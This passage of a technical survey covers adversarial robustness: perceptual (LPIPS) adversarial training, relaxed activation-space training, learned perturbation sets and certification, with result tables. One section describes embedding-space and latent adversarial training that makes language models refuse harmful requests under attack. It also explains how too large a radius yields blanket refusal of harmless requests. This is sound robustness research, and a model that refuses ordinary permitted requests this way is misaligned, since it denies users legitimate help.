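| The classifier itself | 0.4 | 84.1 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 67.4 | 4.9 |
| The classifier itself | 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 16.7 |
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Raising the AlexNet bound from 0.7 to 1.0 almost doubles accuracy against flow attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images and against each of the other attacks. At 1.0, the perturbation set is already too large for L∞ and L2 robustness, but more images are classified correctly under all four attacks because accuracy had been lowest against flow. In the self-bounded version, raising the bound from 0.4 to 0.5 increases accuracy against flow attacks by 36 points.

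These bounds are also inexact, because the training attack can produce images outside them. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to keep the images within the bound in self-bounded training at 0.5, accuracy against all four attacks dropped from 21.9% to 5.8%, close to the result for 0.4 without projection. The images outside the bound were therefore important to the original result, and a bound for PAT applies only to a particular training attack.

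The test attacks were not part of training, but they influenced the choice of bound, and a defender who knew nothing about future attacks could not choose it this way. The attacks' average LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 was 1.13 when measured with AlexNet and 0.88 with a PAT-trained ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues give this difference as their reason for using a bound of 1.0 with AlexNet and 0.5 with the ResNet-50.

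### Accuracy on attacks left out of training

The next table compares PAT with L_p training on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50 and the same test attacks. The row for training on all four attacks uses the maximum strategy.

| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Flow | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
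| L∞, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| All four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Self-bounded PAT does about as well against the four attacks as training on all of them, with slightly lower clean accuracy and a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version is six points more accurate than the self-bounded version against the attacks, but more than ten points less accurate on clean images. Against L∞ attacks alone, ordinary L∞ training is still far better.

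The trade-off is more favourable on ImageNet-100. These tests add an attack on the frequency components that JPEG compression uses. Their bounds come from the human study, with 4/255 for L∞ and 4.7 for L2.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Flow | Colour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
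| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The AlexNet version's accuracy is within one percentage point of L2 training's on clean images and on three of the attacks, and much higher on the flow and colour attacks. This is good evidence that an LPIPS ball covers more kinds of change than an L2 ball for the same loss in clean accuracy.

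Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that attacks people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances but very different L_p distances. An L∞ or L2 ball large enough to contain all these attacks would be too large to train on, but an LPIPS ball with a moderate bound can contain most of them.

The published averages for unseen attacks exaggerate PAT's improvement, however. The averages for L_p-trained networks can be reproduced only by including the LPA attack, which reduces nearly every network's accuracy to about zero, while the averages for PAT leave it out. PAT is still clearly ahead when both networks are compared on the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, the published averages of 25.3% for L2 training and 48.5% for PAT with AlexNet become 33.6% and 53.6% over the same three attacks (L∞, flow and colour). On ImageNet-100, the L2-trained network averages 39.2% over the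 four attacks it did not train on, and self-bounded PAT averages 48.6% over the same four.

On CIFAR-10, PAT even beat networks trained on flow or colour attacks at resisting those attacks, apparently because it trained on a larger set of perturbations. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the training bounds for the two attacks, the accuracy of the networks trained on them rose to 76.1% against flow and 81.2% against colour, well above PAT's. The flow and colour results are less certain than the L∞ and L2 results, which came from AutoAttack. Each flow or colour test used a single gradient-based attack, which can give misleading results if the network masks its gradients.

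### Networks that fool the distance

The main objection to PAT is that its distance comes from a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An attacker could look for an image that is close to the original according to LPIPS but looks very different to a person. The perturbation set would then contain images that should have a different label. A change that nobody can see could also produce a large distance and so fall outside the set. Muthukumar and colleagues state that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to attack.

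The human study suggests that the first error occurs. At a bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes from PPGD and 27% of those from LPA. Both attacks obey the same limit, so the bound alone does not determine how visible a change is. Part of the gap may arise because PPGD leaves more of the permitted distance unused. The gap would also be expected if a stronger search finds more of the visible changes that the distance scores as small. Still, participants judged most of the LPA images identical to the originals, even though the attack fooled the network 98.4% of the time. Most of these errors were therefore failures of the classifier, not changes in the image's true class.

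The choice of network matters even more when measuring robustness. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPA to attack one PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, first with distance measured by the network itself and bounded at 0.25, then with distance measured by AlexNet and bounded at 0.5. The two bounds allow roughly the same average distance. Accuracy was 39.6% in the first case and 2.4% in the second, using the more effective projection method for each.

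A plausible reason for such a large gap is that a self-bounded attack has to change the classifier's decision while barely changing the activations that lead to it. If the class scores were a linear function of φ, with w as the difference between two classes' weights, no permitted change could move the difference between their scores by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An attack bounded by AlexNet can change the classifier's activations by any amount, provided that AlexNet's stay similar. High accuracy under a self-bounded attack may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to other changes that look equally small.

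Self-bounded training has a related weakness, because the perturbation set changes along with the network. In principle, the network could lower its training loss by making its activations more sensitive to harmless pixel changes. Those changes would then exceed the bound and be excluded from training. The gains on other attacks show that this largely did not happen in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

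PAT does not make networks robust over the whole LPIPS ball either. The CIFAR-10 network trained with an AlexNet bound of 1.0 had only 9.8% accuracy against LPA at half that bound. Fast-LPA is evidently much weaker than the full attack. PAT is useful mainly because its robustness carries over to other kinds of attack.

### Making the distance more robust

Several researchers have tried to repair the distance. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen proposed E-LPIPS in 2019, which averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, so an attack has to fool the network on most of the copies at once. In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-LPIPS, which applies adversarial training to the distance itself, and LipSim, which offers a formal guarantee. LipSim uses a network whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so that

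$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

A tiny pixel change therefore can't produce a large perceptual distance, but images that look very different to people can still be a small distance apart. For example, a network that gave the same output for every image would satisfy the inequality and put all images at distance zero from each other. To keep class-changing images out of the perturbation set, the distance has to be large whenever people see a large difference, and no inequality of this form can guarantee that.

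OA-AT computes its LPIPS penalty with an adversarially trained network instead of a standard AlexNet, even though a standard AlexNet agreed best with people in the human study. The participants in that study judged whether they could see a change, but for OA-AT it matters more whether the change alters the class.

Projected displacement is an alternative that needs no pre-trained network. Muthukumar and colleagues report that it separates safe and unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity.

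### Perturbing activations instead of pixels

Kireev and colleagues made perceptual training much faster by dropping the requirement that a perturbation correspond to an image. Suppose LPIPS uses a single layer, so that φ(x) is the activation of that layer and h is the rest of the network. The original attack is

$$\max_\delta\;L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

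They give the change in activation a name of its own, $\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$, and then forget where it came from:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\;L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker now works in an ordinary L2 ball, where projection is trivial. The ball contains every change that an image could cause within the bound, so the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise. It may also contain changes that no image could cause. For example, if two units have equal activations for every image, the relaxed attack can still raise one and lower the other, and a later layer that computes their difference then receives an input it would never receive in practice.

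The full method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the input and the outputs of five stages of the network. Each update starts with all perturbations at zero and takes one gradient step in every chosen layer, scaled to that layer's bound. It then clips the input to the valid pixel range and trains on the result. The bound for layer l, which has $d_l$ values, is

$$\varepsilon_l=\frac1l\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\varepsilon$$

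where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of pixel values. Kireev and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and worked better than the alternatives they tried. The weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human judgements are of no use here, because they belong to a fixed network, and RLAT perturbs one that is still training. RLAT has therefore lost most of its connection to human perception, apart from the idea of measuring changes in activations.

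The aim was robustness to common corruptions, so the comparison is with L2 training at its best radius. All values are accuracies in percent. AugMix here includes its consistency term.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| PAT | 93.4 | 80.6 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
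| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

RLAT improves on L2 training by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet-100. Both gains are small, but the one on CIFAR-10 is probably real, because three runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The gains are larger when RLAT is added to methods that vary the training images. It raises DeepAugment's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.3% to 87.8%. When added to AugMix with its consistency term, it raises accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10-C and by nearly two on ImageNet-100-C.

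The saving in time is much greater. On one GPU, CIFAR-10 training took 0.8 hours with the standard method, 1.3 with L2 perturbations, 1.8 with RLAT and 9.4 with PAT. On ImageNet-100, RLAT took 6.2 hours. The 120 hours listed for PAT are not directly comparable, because that run used a larger network and four GPUs of a different type.

The accuracy comparison also puts PAT at a disadvantage on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues tuned PAT's bound on CIFAR-10, trying only values below 0.1, but on ImageNet-100 they used networks that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist much larger, worst-case changes.

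Laidlaw and colleagues reported that PAT improves robustness to corruptions on ImageNet-100, whereas here it does worse than standard training. The results differ because they used the variant of mCE that counts only the increase in error, on which PAT scores 0.37 and standard training 0.55. PAT networks start with much lower clean accuracy, so their accuracy has less room to fall. The standard network has higher total accuracy over all corruptions, although PAT does best at the highest severity.

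RLAT uses a single gradient step, which could have led to catastrophic overfitting, but it shows no sign of it. Against a multi-step perceptual attack on CIFAR-10, RLAT was more robust than L2 training or PAT when each used the bound that worked best for corruptions. These bounds are small, so the result does not show that one step would be enough at an LPIPS bound of 0.5 or 1.

### Language models: embeddings and hidden layers

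The relaxed attack is especially appealing for text. An attacker who changes the text itself has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each position, and can't move from one token to another in small steps. Searching over these choices at every training step is very slow. But a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and PGD can adjust those numbers in small steps, much as it does with pixels.

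Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, train language models to refuse harmful requests even when an attack perturbs the requests' embeddings. Their loss also includes a part that trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. On five models with two to seven billion parameters, this training made attacks that change the text less successful while largely preserving usefulness. It also required far less computation than searching over tokens for attacks.

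In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations of hidden layers instead. They reason that a hidden layer represents concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a small change there can correspond to many different inputs, including ones the developers never thought of. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, the method usually gave better results than perturbing the input, both on new kinds of attack and on clean data. The best layer and radius can differ between tasks.

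For these methods, a radius means even less on its own than it does for images. A perturbation of length 0.1 is large if a typical embedding has length 0.5 and small if it has length 50, so the same radius is not comparable between two models unless it is scaled by the size of each model's embeddings. The radius also depends on whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. If each of 100 tokens can move by 0.1, the prompt can move by a Euclidean distance of 1. Nobody can look at a perturbed embedding and say whether its meaning has changed, so developers cannot calibrate the radius against human judgements. They have to try several values and measure both robustness and usefulness.

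If the radius is too large, the problem of label changes returns. Suppose the ball around a harmful request includes activations that a harmless request would produce. A model that learns to refuse everywhere in the ball will then also refuse the harmless request. In the extreme case it refuses everything, which makes it equivalent to a constant classifier and perfectly robust by the usual measure. Robustness figures for language models therefore mean little without a test on harmless requests, some of which should resemble harmful ones. The second part of the loss used by Xhonneux and colleagues discourages blanket refusal, and clean images play a similar role in image training.

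### Do these perturbations match any real text?

At the embedding layer, a small perturbation set generally contains no real text except the original. If token embeddings have length 1 and are roughly at right angles to each other, they are about 1.4 apart, so a ball of radius 0.1 around one of them contains no other token. An attack that replaces or adds even one word lies far outside the perturbation set.

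The case is less clear for hidden layers, because each activation there depends on many tokens, and different wordings can produce similar activations. But there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so almost no point in the ball exactly matches an activation that a prompt produces. Some points may be close to such activations, but nothing in the training attack favors them.

According to the argument behind RLAT, a model that behaves correctly at every activation in the ball also behaves correctly on every prompt whose activations fall inside it. This guarantee does not cover prompts whose activations fall outside the ball, which an attacker can also write. Experiments have found that embedding-space training helps against attacks on the text, but this does not follow from the definition of the set. Similarly, training CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 radius of 0.1 helps them against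 corruptions much larger than that.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *UniGame*, tested whether realism matters, using Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. In one version of the training, they perturbed the model's internal representation of an image directly. In another, a small network produced the perturbation, the model's own decoder turned the result into an image, and the model then answered a question about that image. All perturbations had a size limit of 0.02. The table gives percent accuracy on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs.

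| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without perturbations | 79.5 |
| Random noise in the representation | 78.5 |
| Adversarial perturbation of the representation | 78.9 |
| The same, with a similarity limit | 79.6 |
| The same, with a similarity limit and repeated hard examples | 80.2 |
| Decoded to an image | 81.5 |
| Decoded, with a similarity limit | 82.2 |
| Decoded, with a check of meaning and repeated hard examples | 83.4 |

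Adversarial perturbations that did not have to correspond to an image lowered accuracy slightly. When both kinds of perturbation had a similarity limit, those decoded to an image did 2.6 points better than those that were not. Su and colleagues conclude that perturbations should stay close to realistic images.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because decoding an image and encoding it again can turn a perturbation of 0.02 into a much larger change, and the decoded images also serve as additional training data. The table measures accuracy on ordinary questions, not under attack. The full method improved results on two harder tests, by 4.8 points on one with unusual photographs and 6.2 points on one with deliberately misleading questions, but neither test involves searching for the worst input within a bound.

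Text has no direct equivalent of the decoding step. The simplest substitute would replace each perturbed embedding with the nearest real token, but at a small radius this returns the original text. Adversarial training on real text therefore requires the slow search over tokens that embedding-space training was meant to avoid.

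## Perturbation sets learned from example pairs

The way snow changes a photo of a street sign is hard to describe with a formula, but it is easy to photograph the sign on a clear day and again in a snowstorm. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) use pairs like this to train a neural network that alters images. A short list of numbers controls the alteration, and the perturbation set contains every image the network can produce while those numbers stay within a fixed distance of their usual values. The attacker searches over these numbers instead of the pixels.

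### From image pairs to a ball of codes

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder network, which is trained to rebuild the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The decoder therefore learns to produce sensible images from nearby codes as well, so it can generate new images from new codes.

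Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), whose decoder also receives the unaltered image x. The code then only has to describe the alteration. For a foggy photograph, it might record how thick the fog is, while the objects in the scene come from x. The system has three parts:

- an encoder, which sees x and its altered version $\tilde x$ and gives a mean $\mu(x,\tilde x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x,\tilde x)$ for the code;
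- a prior network, which sees only x and predicts the likely codes through $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$;
- a decoder g, which turns x and a code z into an altered image.

With q as the encoder's distribution over codes and p as the distributions given by the other two networks, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z|x,\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

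The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes of real alterations close to those that the prior network predicts, so that a ball around the predicted mean contains most of them. The perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\big\{g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

PGD works on u almost as it does on pixels. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the decoder, and projection only shortens u to length ε when it is longer. Because σ(x) depends on the image, the same radius can allow a large change to one image and a small change to another.

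### Checking the set against real alterations

Wong and Kolter require two things of a learned set. First, it should contain a close approximation of each real alteration, so that adversarial training does not miss any. They check this on test pairs by searching the latent ball for the code whose output is nearest to $\tilde x$. Second, the set should give real alterations a high probability, which matters when training uses randomly drawn codes. They check this by measuring the average distance between $\tilde x$ and the outputs of five random codes.

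| Alteration | Error of the best code found | Average error of random codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, scaling and placement, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 12 corruptions, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting, indoor scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| L∞ noise of radius 0.3, MNIST | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The best code is about five to eight times as accurate as a random one for the first three alterations, but hardly better for L∞ noise, probably because independent noise has no structure for a code to describe. Learned sets are therefore better suited to structured changes such as fog than to the noise in an ordinary L_p ball.

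Even with an error of 0.005, real corrupted images lie near the learned set but not exactly in it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this error corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per value, or 18/255, which is more than twice the customary L∞ radius on CIFAR-10.

Wong and Kolter prove that a CVAE meets both requirements if training brings its objective close enough to its optimum, but they note that real autoencoders may never get that close. The theorems also do not limit the error of the worst image in the set. In Wong and Kolter's example, the error is zero for nearly all codes but rises to height a in a spike of width 2/a². With a = 100, the average error is below 0.01 and the worst error is 100. An attack searches for codes with a high loss, so it could find a spike that random samples almost never reach. A decoder can therefore be accurate on average and still supply adversarial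 training with images that no longer show their labelled class.

### A radius in latent space

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode every pair in a validation set and take the largest distance from the prior network's mean. If the encoder gives pair i the mean code $m_i$, and the prior network predicts a mean $c_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the radius is

$$\varepsilon=\max_i\,\big\|(m_i-c_i)/s_i\big\|_2$$

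On CIFAR-10, the most extreme pair sets the radius at 28, although half the corrupted images have codes within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. Wong and Kolter accept this because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that leaves out real attacks. But the decoder has few examples to learn from in the outer part of the ball, so its outputs there are more likely to be unrealistic.

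The latent radius has some meaning within one model. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. But radii cannot be compared between models. When Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of original and corrupted versions, instead of always starting from the original, the same data gave a radius of 34.

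### Training against learned corruptions

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wong and Kolter used the 12 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C other than noise, all at the highest severity. They held three further corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) out of training. They trained WideResNet-28-10 classifiers, using seven-step PGD at the full latent radius of 28 for adversarial training. On one GPU, the CVAE took 22 hours to train and the adversarially trained classifier took another 28 hours.

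The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns show accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on the latent code.

| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| L∞ adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
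| Random CVAE samples | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| CVAE adversarial | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

(The paper's text gives 17.8% for training on corrupted images at radius 3.9, but its table of results has 37.2% there and 17.8% at 10.2.)

Training a classifier on random CVAE samples works better than training it on the corrupted images the CVAE learned from, even on unseen corruptions. The decoder can blend corruptions and vary their strength, which makes the training data more varied. Searching for the worst code during training does not improve average accuracy on the 12 corruptions, but it raises accuracy under attack at radius 10.2 by 12 points.

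The comparison of networks under attack favours the two CVAE methods, because the attack uses the same decoder as their training. The other networks never trained on the decoder's outputs, and the standard and L∞-trained ones didn't train on corrupted images either. Wong and Kolter used only PGD for these tests, so a stronger attack could lower the scores. The results stop at a radius of 10.2, although training used a radius of 28, so they leave out the most strongly altered quarter of the images.

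### Training against changes of lighting

The second experiment uses photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The scenes have no unaltered version, so Wong and Kolter trained the CVAE on random pairs of photographs from the same scene. The classifier labels each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper, and the values are percentages of correctly labelled pixels. The radii of 7.35, 8.81 and 17 contain half, three quarters and all of the validation codes.

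| Training | Varied lighting | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting condition | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| All real lighting conditions | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random CVAE samples | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| CVAE adversarial | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

This time, training on the real photographs works better than training on random CVAE samples. Adversarial training gains eight points at the largest radius but loses 3.5 points under ordinary changes of lighting. The real photographs are the better choice for someone who expects varied lighting but no attacker, and they don't require a generator.

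At radius 17, the attack starts to add dark shadows that hide the objects. The label is still correct, but the image may no longer contain enough information to determine it. Setting the radius to the largest distance in the validation set therefore does not guarantee that every image in the ball is usable.

### Certificates over a learned set

Randomised smoothing can prove robustness without analysing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy version and returns the most common answer. Wong and Kolter add the noise to the latent code instead. If the top class has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the code smaller than

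$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3.19, a certificate at radius 3.9 requires about 89% agreement. Wong and Kolter estimate p from 10,000 samples and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all the samples agree, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.2σ.

| σ | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 |
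|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% may be a misprint. It equals the clean accuracy, so if it is correct, every correctly classified image has at least 80% agreement, yet more than half of them have less than the 89% needed at a radius of 3.9.

At radius 3.9, the best certified accuracy is 39.4%, compared with 66.1% under attack for the adversarially trained network. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so these figures do not show which network is more robust. None of the networks could certify any image at radius 10.2. On the lighting data, smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35. The smoothed network's accuracy under varied lighting was 30.7%, lower than that of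 a network trained on a single lighting condition.

These certificates do not cover changes outside the learned set. The network with σ = 3.19 has the most certified robustness, but on the three unseen corruptions it scores 65.0%, three points below standard training. A certificate covers a real foggy photograph only if some code in the ball reproduces it exactly.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use formal verification instead of random sampling. They join the decoder and the classifier into one network whose input is the latent code, and try to prove that its answer is the same throughout the ball. Many image generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that most verifiers cannot handle exactly. The method therefore encloses the sigmoid between straight lines:

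1. Try to prove the property for every value between the lines. If this works, it also holds for the real network.
2. If it fails, check whether the counter-example is possible with the real sigmoid.
3. If not, tighten the lines around that counter-example and try again.

A genuine counter-example may still come from a faulty decoder, so Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting it to see whether the classifier made a mistake or the decoder produced a bad image. Inspection does not help when the decoder leaves out real changes, because leaving them out makes a proof easier to find. In the extreme case, if the decoder ignored its code and always returned x, any classifier that is right on x would pass.

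Verification over learned sets has since become a standard test problem. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that requires tools to verify an MNIST classifier over the sheared digits that a generator produces.

### Learning weather from unmatched images

Matched pairs are often hard to collect, because few people photograph the same street from the same spot in sun and snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two separate collections, such as signs in clear weather and other signs in snow. They learn a model of natural variation G(x, δ), in which δ controls how the weather changes, and then solve

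$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

With G(x, δ) = x + δ, this is ordinary adversarial training. For weather, Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an image-translation system that separates an image's content from variable features such as snow. MUNIT is trained to make the altered images, as a group, look like the second collection.

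A model can match the two groups without preserving labels. It could turn every clear stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and every clear speed-limit sign into a snowy stop sign, and still produce a realistic collection. MUNIT tries to prevent this by separating content from weather, but this gives less direct evidence about the label than a matched pair does.

Robey and colleagues compare three ways to use the model. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient with respect to δ. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random values of δ and keeps the ones with the highest loss. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on all the random draws. In the published pseudocode, MRT is a weak search because it compares the total loss of whole batches instead of finding the worst draw for each image. This may explain why MRT's results are usually close to MDA's.

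They tested MRT on CURE-TSR, a set of street-sign images with five levels of damage. The model learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier trained on labelled images at level 0. The two baselines also used the labels at level 2. The table gives accuracy in percent at level 5.

| Change | Standard training | PGD training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
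| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT gains 8 to 17 points over the better baseline, although the model was not trained on damage this severe. Robustness can therefore extend beyond the learned set, at least to stronger versions of the same change.

On ImageNet, Robey and colleagues learned each corruption from ten classes and tested classifiers on 50 others. Compared with standard training, MDA raised accuracy from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, from 41.1% to 50.0% on contrast, from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightness, from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog and from 16.3% to 36.0% on frost. AugMix beat MDA on fog, with 29.1%. On snow, contrast and brightness it scored about 1% or less, below the 2% expected from guessing, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

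A perturbation model learned from one data set can also be used on another, with some loss of accuracy. On CURE-TSR snow images, standard training reached 52.0% accuracy. MDA reached 62.2% with a snow model learned from ImageNet images and 74.5% with one learned from CURE-TSR itself. Applying two models in sequence raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9% on house numbers that differed from the training images in both brightness and contrast.

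All these figures are average accuracies on altered images, with no attacker choosing the alteration, so they do not measure how well the classifiers withstand the worst δ. On one brightness test, taking five gradient steps instead of one lowered MAT's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%, while MRT improved slightly with more draws. MAT did best on some other changes, including haze and rain on CURE-TSR.

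Robey and colleagues did not study the radius; in every experiment, they let each control number range from −1 to 1, with two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones. The strength of the snow at the edge of this range depends on the images in the second collection, so choosing that collection partly sets the radius. Robey's dissertation extends the approach to training data from several sources, including medical images.

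### Better generators

The quality of the generator affects the classifier's accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved a contrast model at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained classifiers with each version. After ten steps the model produced only noise, and the resulting classifier did about as well as one with standard training. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the contrast model improved.

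Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, produce much more realistic images than these early systems. In adversarial training, researchers have used them mainly to supply extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses their internal features to guide the classifier. Both uses can improve robustness, but the trainer still has to define a perturbation set.

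*TRAIL* (2025) comes closer to a generated set, though it is an attack and not a training method. It builds on an approach that changes an image's latent code and reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, so that the result looks natural. TRAIL also updates the diffusion model's weights during the attack, because images that follow the natural distribution too closely make weaker attacks. Training this way would not use a fixed perturbation set, since the same latent radius allows different perturbations when the decoder changes from one image to the next. Running a diffusion model at every attack step would also make training much slower.

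A more realistic generator would omit fewer real changes and produce fewer broken images, but it would not necessarily preserve the class. If a change to the code turns a frog into a deer, a better generator would only make the deer look more realistic. Matched pairs give some protection against this because both images show the same object. For codes between and beyond the pairs, someone still has to inspect the images to decide how large the radius can be.
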